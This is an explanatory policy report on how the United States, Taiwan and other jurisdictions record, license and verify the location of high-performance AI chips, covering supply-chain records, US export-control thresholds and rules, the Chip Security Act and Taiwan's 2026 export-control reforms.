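# How the EU, China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea track high-performance AI chips

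## What does it mean to track an AI chip, and who already knows where the chips are?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Server makers install several of these chips in one machine, an AI server, which is usually what buyers order and freight companies ship. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Enforcing such restrictions depends on knowing which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Tracking means establishing these facts with evidence and keeping the information current as the chips change hands.

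The United States cannot track AI chips alone, because most of what happens to a chip happens in other countries. Taiwan fabricates most AI chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory inside them. Japan and the Netherlands, an EU member, make equipment that advanced chip factories need. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the newest lithography machines, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. China, the main target of the American restrictions, has recently built up extensive export-control powers of its own.

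### From the drawing board to the data centre

Nvidia designs its data-centre GPUs in California and contracts out the manufacturing. In its annual report for fiscal year 2026, it names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung as foundries that make its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. CoWoS, a packaging technology, joins processor and memory in one unit, and subcontractors such as Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the final product. The foundry has production records and knows which company placed the order, but it has no particular reason to know which data centre will run the chip.

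A finished GPU has a serial number, which Nvidia (2023) says owners can find on a sticker on the card, along with a scannable bar code, or read through software. It also has a separate electronic identifier, the UUID, which the manual for Nvidia's command-line tool lists as another way to identify a single device. The identifiers needed for a chip-by-chip record therefore already exist. A sticker alone is weak evidence, however. Asia Times (2026) reported that US prosecutors allege smugglers reused serial-number labels on dummy servers to get past inspectors.

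The chip is then sold, often several times. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a GPU may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each seller has an invoice naming the next buyer, but usually no information beyond that. Even Nvidia relies partly on estimates. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, it estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan in fiscal 2026 was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia may well know more about particular orders than it publishes, but this figure covers revenue and can't be used to locate individual chips.

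Repairs create new records once the server is running. If a GPU fails, the owner may ask the server maker for a replacement. Dell's *PowerEdge* support instructions show technicians how to match the faulty part to its slot, and recommend the serial number as the easiest identifier to search for. A repair request therefore links a chip's serial number to a customer, but only if the chip fails and its holder is willing to report it.

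Software can provide much more information. Nvidia offers data-centre operators a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program on each machine, which streams data on temperature, power, errors and utilisation to Nvidia's cloud. The operator can then view its inventory by site. On the two newest chip generations, the service also checks integrity. The GPU signs measurements of its own configuration with a certificate held on the device, and a remote Nvidia server compares them with the expected values. Nvidia says these checks run daily or on demand. They are good evidence that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, but poorer evidence of where it is, since the site groupings appear to depend on how the customer enrolled its machines. The service is also voluntary, and when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, it said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology,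 kill switches or backdoors.

The table below matches each of these records with the government best placed to demand it. It assumes only that a state can compel a company established on its territory to hand over documents. The specific legal powers differ from place to place.

| Stage | Who holds a record | What is in it | Government best placed to demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and first sale | Nvidia | Orders, serial numbers, invoices to direct customers | United States |
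| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, Samsung | Production volumes for each customer | Taiwan, South Korea |
| Server assembly | Server makers and their subcontractors | Which GPUs went into which server | The state where the firm or its plant is |
| Border crossing | Exporter, importer, both customs services | Declared type of goods, quantity, value, consignee | Each state already has its own declaration |
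| Distribution and resale | Distributor, reseller | Invoice to the next buyer | The state where the reseller is established |
| Operation | Data-centre operator; sometimes the server maker or Nvidia | Asset inventory, repair requests, telemetry | The state where the data centre stands; the United States for Nvidia's copy |

Tracking is weakest in the middle of the supply chain. Customs forms generally describe goods by tariff category, which is much less specific than a serial number, and a small reseller may dissolve before anyone asks for its invoices. US regulations require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. But the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found gaps in enforcement and called for stronger verification requirements for intermediaries.

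### Four different activities

People use the word "tracking" for at least four things, and a government can do any one of them without the others.

An official decides whether to grant an **export licence** before the goods leave. The file contains what the applicant declared about the buyer and the intended use. Unless the licence carries reporting conditions, the official may hear nothing more. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export.

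**Recording a sale** documents one transfer on one date. Companies do this privately every time they issue an invoice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, proposed in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that the government collect this information too, with BIS requiring a notification for each export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip.

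**Keeping a register of holders** means listing each chip with its current holder and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners and data-centre operators report their chips to a central regulator and every sale triggers an update; it rates this as feasible in under a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start the record at the factory and add ownership history and declared use. Some proposals follow chips to the end of their lives, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the resulting register to the accounting systems for nuclear material. Without a record of disposal, a holder could sell a chip secretly and claim to have scrapped it. Even a register that covers disposal relies on what people report, which may be false.

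**Verifying location** means checking those reports, either by sending an inspector or by having a trusted server time a signal to the chip and back. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist and critic of location tracking, points out that a GPU in a Singapore server might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China (Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*). Location data alone can't distinguish these cases, but comparing it with a register would at least show who is supposed to have the GPU. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) treats location, user and use as separate things to verify, each with its own methods.

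In American politics, "chip tracking" mostly refers to location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to confirm where exported chips are, through facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, one of at least four chip-export bills that lawmakers were pushing.

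### The vocabulary of export control

Export controls usually begin with a *control list*, a legal list of goods that nobody may export without a licence. Entries for AI chips are generally based on computing performance. Many countries take their lists from international regimes, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members, including Russia, must agree unanimously on each addition. CSIS says adding an item can take up to three years even in good conditions. This is one reason governments that want to control AI chips have looked for ways to do so on their own.

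A *catch-all control* requires a licence for unlisted goods when the use or the user is of concern, typically because of weapons of mass destruction or a military purpose. An *entity list* names organisations to which exports are restricted. Huawei, for example, is on the US Entity List.

The *end user* is the organisation that finally operates the chip, as distinct from distributors and resellers. *Diversion* is delivering a chip, or moving it on, to an unauthorised place or user. *Remote access* is using chips over a network from another country. The chips stay where they are, so customs has no shipment to examine. Avellar still treats cloud access as something that US export regulations might cover in future.

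### Chips that never meet a customs officer

Border controls record a chip only when it crosses a border. A lawful importer files one declaration on arrival, and after that the owner can usually move the chip to another building, lease it or sell it within the country without telling customs. On paper, American rules also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but a licence requirement creates a record only when the chip's holder applies for a licence. The CNAS notification proposal would fill that gap.

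The same blind spot exists inside the United States. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* points out that Chinese firms operating there may buy the chips that Nvidia cannot export to China without a licence.

Old stock makes tracking harder. Reuters, in an investigation carried by the South China Morning Post, found tenders in which 11 little-known Chinese retailers had supplied servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Buying and selling those chips was legal in mainland China, and Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had drawn on stockpiles from before the US rules tightened. To settle that, an investigator would have needed each chip's serial number and the date it entered the country, not just a customs total.

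### Reasons to track chips, and reasons not to

The most common argument for tracking is that chips get past export controls. Estimates of smuggling into China run to hundreds of thousands of chips. BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and a limited number of overseas checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody should expect enforcement to stop all smuggling. On this view, tracking is useful because it generates leads and makes smuggling more expensive.

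Another aim is to see who could train the largest AI models. A developer might hide a big training run by spreading it across many small sites, but this is less efficient than using one large cluster, so it takes more hardware in total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a register covering a large fraction of existing chips would therefore be hard to evade. But it also warns that newer training methods can mix different kinds of hardware, which would let an evader supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

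Energy and public-computing planners need less detail. A ministry deciding where to reinforce the grid, or how much computing to buy for its universities, needs totals by site but could do without serial numbers. A register of data centres might be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests one for sites that draw more than a megawatt, roughly the power used by 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

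Verifying a future international agreement on AI would be the most demanding use of chip tracking. Avellar suggests that export enforcement could serve as a trial for the methods. But export enforcement covers only chips sold abroad, and the parties to a treaty would presumably also want to count the chips each keeps at home, including those it designs and makes itself.

The first objection is cost. Chip companies have occasionally tracked their products by hand, with employees who watched the production run and accounted for every sealed crate until it reached its destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and prone to abuse, and it could hardly work for millions of chips. Hoefer expects any mandate to burden law-abiding firms while experienced smugglers work around it. The Semiconductor Industry Association,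 a US trade group, opposes on-chip requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA (2026)). The claim of infeasibility looks weaker since November 2026, when Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so for now the only source for this is a supporter of the bill.

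Concerns about secrecy and security are harder to answer. A complete register would show how much computing power every AI developer has, which would interest competitors, and where that computing power is, which would interest a foreign military. Hoefer warns that tracking features could become targets for spoofing and attack. The risk depends a good deal on the design. A ministry's file of serial numbers could leak, while a function on the chip that responds to outside signals gives attackers something new to probe on every machine.

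Whether buyers accept tracking may also depend on which government does it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a US mandate would make buyers think the American government was gaining more control over the technology they had bought. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that timed-signal verification protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. Even if that is right, a data centre operator in Osaka or Frankfurt may object to Washington holding the results, though it might accept a register kept by its own government.

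## How do United States rules reach chips in the other jurisdictions?

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, cover most of the AI chips in Osaka and Frankfurt, including chips that have never been in the United States. Whether an item covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use (BIS, 2022). This matters for tracking because BIS usually has no record of a sale that doesn't need a licence.

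### Which chips and servers the rules cover

BIS gives each controlled item a classification number. In 2022 it created 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers, electronic assemblies and certain components that contain them, according to *New Export Control Rules Target China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A data-centre GPU therefore falls under 3A090 and the server that contains it under 4A090. Some AI hardware also belongs in other categories, for example because it encrypts data. BIS marks those entries with the letter z and applies much the same controls.

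The main test for a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation**

A chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. If the results differ, the regulation uses the highest. The regulation treats a multiplication and the addition that follows as one step and then doubles the total, but Nvidia already counts them as two operations in its published speeds.

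An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the stricter class, 3A090.a. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 296 trillion. Its TPP is about 2,370, less than half the threshold.

A company could easily get around a limit based on TPP alone by splitting one large chip into several small ones, so BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more. The milder class, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. It also covers chips with a TPP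 from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. The H20 has a density of about 2.9 and a TPP just under 2,400, so it falls just outside both classes. In April 2025, however, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China.

BIS set these thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They appear to still be in force, since BIS's summary of its latest rule, from November 2026, lists no change to them.

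### A server built in Taiwan and sold to Japan

The foreign direct product rule extends the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule has several versions for different goods and countries. The version for AI chips is in section 734.9(h) of the EAR.

1. **The item.** The server contains chips above the 3A090.a threshold, so it falls under 4A090 or one of the z entries. An ordinary office server would drop out here.
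2. **The technology.** The rule applies if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It also applies if the item comes from a plant that is itself the product of such technology, or if a major component of the plant is. Nvidia's designs are American and TSMC's factories use American equipment, so AI servers built around Nvidia chips should meet this condition easily.
3. **The destination.** The seller must know that the item is going to "any location worldwide". Japan obviously qualifies, and at this point the server is subject to the EAR.
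4. **The licence.** BIS requires licences for AI chips going to certain groups of countries. Japan is not in those groups, so an ordinary sale to a Japanese company needs no licence.
5. **The buyer and the use.** The answer changes if the Japanese buyer has a Chinese parent company, or if it plans to rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.
6. **The next sale.** If the Japanese operator later sells the server to another company in Japan, American law calls this an in-country transfer. The operator is now the one who must check the buyer and the use.

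Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the server can remain subject to American law for years after it arrives in Japan. But if every sale is an ordinary one, nobody has to report any of them to BIS, so the rule doesn't provide the US government with a record of where the server is.

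TSMC and Samsung face a further rule as manufacturers. A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship certain advanced logic chips must presume that they are 3A090.a chips for data centres. A BIS notice (2026) lists three ways to overcome this presumption, which involve approved or authorised chip designers and approved packaging companies. The rule gives foundries a strong reason to find out who designed a chip and what it can do, but not where it will run.

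### The AI Diffusion Framework of 2025

For a few months, the United States planned to require a licence for AI chips almost everywhere. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, sorted the world into three groups. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were in the favoured group, along with ten of the EU's 27 members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. The other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group, which faced limits on how much computing power it could import. China was in the third group, for which BIS would generally refuse licences.

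The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, just before companies had to start complying. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". But in June 2026 eCFR's *Regional stability*, the online text of the relevant section, still contained the framework's licence requirement for "any destination worldwide", although BIS was not enforcing it.

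Since November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. The AI Diffusion Framework moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide licensing section. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, companies had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes this guidance as a response to confusion in the industry. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to obtain high-end processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia. Two and a half weeks later, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License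 Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered servers as well as individual chips.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the basis for the current rules. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS collects comments. It formally removes the AI Diffusion Framework and adds two relevant controls, one on five countries and one on data centres.

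Anyone exporting advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, now needs a licence. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Sellers that file certain reports do not need a licence to supply companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. BIS has published instructions for these reports and warns that they may change.

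None of the five jurisdictions is on the new list, but it still affects their companies. For example, a Taiwanese manufacturer needs a licence to ship servers to a Japanese company's data centre in Malaysia, whereas a report is enough if the data centre belongs to an American company. BIS is therefore likely to learn much more about AI chips going from Taiwan to Southeast Asia than about those going from Taiwan to Japan.

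The choice of countries is open to criticism. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion. It also questions how much licences would achieve beyond what better enforcement of the existing rules could. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. That gives Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU a reason to know where their chips go, even though the rule does not require them to keep a register.

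The other new control covers remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China).

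"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. The total covers linked data centres as well as single sites, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a service across connected buildings. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

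This control can apply to chips already in a data centre. If an operator in Frankfurt buys servers for German customers and later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese group, it may need a licence even though the servers have not moved. Data centres already providing such services have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster says that some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, so there may be disputes about past conduct.

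To comply, an operator has to know who ultimately owns its customers and how much computing power each uses. The operator keeps this information, and BIS sees it only through a licence application or an investigation.

### How much BIS learns from a sale

The table shows how the rules apply to the same Taiwanese server when the buyer or the use changes. It assumes that the parties know the relevant facts and that no other restriction applies.

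| Buyer and use | US licence needed? | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese operator in Japan, serving Japanese customers | No | Nothing |
| Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company, in Japan | Yes | Licence application |
| Japanese operator in Japan, renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company | Yes | Licence application |
| Japanese operator's data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Licence application |
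| American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if the seller reports | Report from the seller |

Most legitimate sales within Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU probably belong in the first row, so even a complete archive of American licences would leave out a large share of the chips there.

BIS can attach conditions to a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, makes approval for sales of H200-class chips to China depend on customer checks, a cap on volume and testing in the United States. BIS can also send officials to check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks usually depend on the cooperation of the company and the host government, because American officials have no general right to enter premises abroad.

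BIS can punish companies that obstruct a check by adding them to the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes a round of additions that included companies in China, Malaysia and Singapore. The reasons BIS gave for the round included "evasive or misleading behavior" during end-use checks. Losing access to American goods is a serious penalty for an established server maker but matters much less to a shell company that its owners can close and replace.

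### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported.

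The bill as introduced would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled AI chips, and on products containing them, before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. Within a year, it would have to study whether further security mechanisms were needed.

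The 2025 text did not specify exactly how manufacturers should verify location. A House committee text followed in March 2026. Two methods in Newsroom America's later account, inspections and company attestations, need no new chip function, which weakens the argument that the bill requires untested hardware. But these methods are less useful, because an inspection shows where a chip was only on that day, and an attestation depends on the company reporting accurately.

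Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. Supporters of such bills often try to attach them to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. These attempts can fail. In 2025, the Senate's defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but the final version did not.

Semiconductor companies object mainly to the cost and the schedule. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. Critics of the 180-day deadline say that major changes to a chip's architecture normally take two to three years.

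Supporters reply that location checks need no new architecture. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Transformer that the processors already contain the encryption key the checks would use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that the system could be ready in as little as six months and that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Timed signals would also require 100 to 500 trusted servers near major data centres. At about $25,000 each a year, these would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's revenue.

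Supporters of location verification seem to be right that it is feasible, at least for recent Nvidia chips. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and Foster's account of what Nvidia told him privately supports this. The cost estimates are less certain. They come from supporters, and they cover firmware and servers but not the work of investigating thousands of chips that fail to respond because of a power cut, a firewall or a repair.

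Even if the firmware is cheap, buyers wary of an American mandate may turn to Huawei or other suppliers. Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's when Transformer described this risk, so buyers who wanted the best hardware had few alternatives, but this could change. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this desire "may not exist for much longer". The November 2026 rule suggests that the government still wants to restrict access, although it has also opened a route for H200 sales to China.

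Most of the new duties would reach chip holders in the five jurisdictions indirectly. The bill's requirements would apply to exporters and people who transfer chips abroad, who would have to pass them on through sales contracts and licence conditions. Depending on the final text and the method that Commerce accepted, a data-centre operator in Seoul might have to keep the verification software running, let its servers answer timed signals, admit an inspector or sign a statement about where its chips are. Under the 2025 bill, the duty to report diversion would fall on those with a licence or other authorisation, so a Korean operator that needed neither to buy its servers might not have to report it.

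In China, the requirement would apply to chips sold under licence but not to those already smuggled in. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the bill appeared, so a Chinese buyer might face pressure in China to refuse the checks that its American licence required.

The rules would be hard to enforce on older chips in every jurisdiction. A chip already in Japan, for example, could stay there without any new mechanism. But if its owner sold it to another Japanese company, the sale would be an in-country transfer, and under the 2025 text the chip would first need location verification. BIS would be unlikely to notice if the two companies ignored this requirement.

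## What does Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, control and record?

When a Taiwanese company sells an AI server to an ordinary customer in Japan, US law usually requires no licence, so BIS has no record of the sale. Taiwan's government could record such sales. Taiwanese factories produce most AI chips, and Taiwanese firms build many of the servers that hold them, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). In early December 2026, Taiwan had no export control specifically for AI chips, though the government had announced one and was working out the details.

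### Permits for strategic high-tech commodities

Taiwan's export controls are based on the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), which prohibits exporting "strategic high-tech commodities" without authorisation. Exporters must truthfully declare the intended use and the end user, and need permission to change either.

Goods can fall into this category in three ways, set out in a ministry notice, 經濟部's *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022). First, they can be on a control list. There are general lists of dual-use and military goods, and separate lists for exports to North Korea, Iran and Russia. Second, a catch-all control covers unlisted goods that might help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. The notice gives eight warning signs, such as a freight company as the final recipient or a buyer who will not name the end user. Third, the category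 includes imports for which the exporting country wants a guarantee from Taiwan's government.

Exporters apply to the International Trade Administration, an agency of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require transaction documents and evidence of the end use. That evidence can be either a certificate from the importing country's government or a written assurance from the foreign importer or end user. A shell company could easily sign such an assurance. If the goods originally came from a country that must approve their re-export, the exporter generally has to submit that approval too.

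The trade agency's (貿易署) flow chart, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), allows three working days for a routine application. If an application is doubtful, the authority responsible for that type of product has ten working days to judge whether the declared use makes sense, and Taiwan's offices abroad or other agencies have 15 to look into the buyer. The agency also asks for the opinion of an American unit that helps with checks, so US officials can already influence Taiwanese permit decisions.

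A standard permit lasts six months and can cover several shipments. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can get a three-year permit for multiple countries, buyers and end users. These companies also appear to need no permit for exports to the United States or Japan, unless the buyer is on Taiwan's entity list.

### When is an unauthorised export a crime?

The penalty for exporting strategic high-tech commodities without a permit depends mainly on the destination. Anyone who sends them to a *restricted region* faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$92,500), or both. For any other destination, the offence is administrative. The agency can impose a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspend the company's right to trade for up to a year, or cancel its registration as an exporter.

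Taipei Times (2026) reported in March that the restricted regions for high-end chips are Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. China is not on the list because of a 2012 decision. Until then, employees who exported controlled goods to China without a permit could go to prison for up to five years. Shih (2012) reported in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* that the government decided to remove this criminal liability except for 12 types of item related to chipmaking equipment.

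Lai Chung-chiang, who heads the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, a Taipei think tank, wants the government to put China back on the list. Lai points out that the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports is 20 years in the United States and ten in Japan. Taiwan's fines are small for this trade. At the same press conference, a colleague of Lai's cited a US indictment over Super Micro servers that allegedly reached China through Taiwan, with transactions of more than US$2.5 billion since 2024. A single maximum fine is less than 0.004% of that amount. Losing the right to export would be a heavier penalty, except for a shell company.

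Some AI servers may not count as strategic high-tech commodities. The Taipei Times says that the Act classifies advanced chips as such, but the government plans to add AI servers and advanced chips to the control list, which suggests that at least some are not on it. An exporter needs no Taiwanese permit for an unlisted server unless something about the deal triggers the catch-all control. Selling a listed server to China without a permit can bring a fine, but the sale itself is not a crime in Taiwan, whether or not the server is listed.

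Prosecutors therefore have to rely on other offences. In May 2026, Taiwanese authorities made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, on charges of falsifying documents. In August, prosecutors charged nine people with using false paperwork to send servers to China (Stan 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). Such charges would not cover a seller who truthfully declared that a server was going to an unlisted company in Shanghai. Taiwanese officials warn prospective sellers that they may be breaking American rules, but cannot prosecute them for doing so.

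Where the Act's criminal provisions apply, companies can be liable for what their employees do. In a case dating from 2018, the Taiwan High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed appeals by the prosecutors and by GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte. The court said the company had a duty to set up export-compliance procedures, train its staff and carry out internal checks. If unauthorised exports of AI servers to China became a crime, server makers would have a strong reason to check their sales teams more closely.

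### The entity list

Taiwan restricts sales to particular Chinese companies. Its catch-all control requires a permit to sell even unlisted goods to a buyer on the entity list. In June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC, China's top chipmaker, to the list, so Taiwanese companies now need permission to do business with them. This was a change in policy. Before the listings, CSIS had found that no US ally had publicly imposed such controls on Chinese AI and semiconductor companies.

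In September 2025 the ministry added 279 entities to its export control list and removed seven, bringing the total to more than 10,800, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* (2025). 科技新報's *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) reports another update on 9 June 2026.

Even a long entity list cannot stop a buyer from ordering through a company that is not on it. The penalties are also weak. The Act ties criminal liability to the region, not the buyer, so even an unauthorised sale of AI servers to Huawei in China seems to be only an administrative offence.

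### The reform of 2026

Much of the pressure for change has come from trade negotiations with the United States. The two sides signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026. The United States cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwan's promises included investment in American technology industries. In Article 5.2, Taiwan also agreed to align its export controls with the US foreign direct product rule for semiconductors, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

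In June, Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese officials were considering controls on AI chips above a certain level of computing power. These would cover all customers in China, not just those on the entity list. Officials had not decided how closely to copy the American rules. The ministry confirmed that it was discussing controls on advanced chips with the United States (The Straits Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026). A week later, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin said that work on the legal amendments had begun but that the security, science and finance authorities had to be consulted before anything was final (科技新報, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, 2026).

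Kung went further in October, telling Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that smugglers would face up to five years in prison under the Foreign Trade Act once the controls took effect. Kung gave no start date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026).

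Kung's plan implies two legal changes. The first is adding AI servers to the control list, which would require exporters to get a permit. The second is making China a restricted region for these goods. Otherwise, under the current Act, exporting them there without a permit would still lead only to administrative penalties. The Act lets the ministry make both changes by public notice, without waiting for the legislature.

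*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in early November the ministry was planning to align Taiwan's regulations with the foreign direct product rule. It is unclear what this would mean in practice. Taiwan might just adopt the American list of controlled chips and servers, or it might try to control servers that Taiwanese companies build in other countries.

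The second option would be much more ambitious. CSIS says that no US ally has a meaningful equivalent of the American rule. As an example of the consequences, it describes how Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries after Japan tightened controls on certain chemicals for South Korea in 2019. Taiwanese server makers could do something similar if Taiwan controlled only what left the island. American law would still cover the servers, but the Taiwanese government would have no export record of them.

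On 6 December the ministry said it was still studying wider controls and discussing them with companies. It also said that several cases of servers diverted through third countries were under judicial investigation, and that it had held 18 sessions during the year to remind businesses of Taiwanese and foreign export rules. Two days later, Kung promised to punish illegal transshipment severely (林, 2026, *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制 龔明鑫：查出違規轉運將嚴懲*).

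| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permits for goods on the existing control lists | In force |
| Permits for sales to Huawei, SMIC and others on the entity list | In force; Huawei and SMIC added June 2025 |
| AI servers and advanced chips on the control list | Announced October 2026, no start date |
| Prison for unauthorised exports of AI chips to any buyer in China | Announced October 2026, no start date |
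| Alignment with the US foreign direct product rule | Promised in the February 2026 agreement, details not settled |

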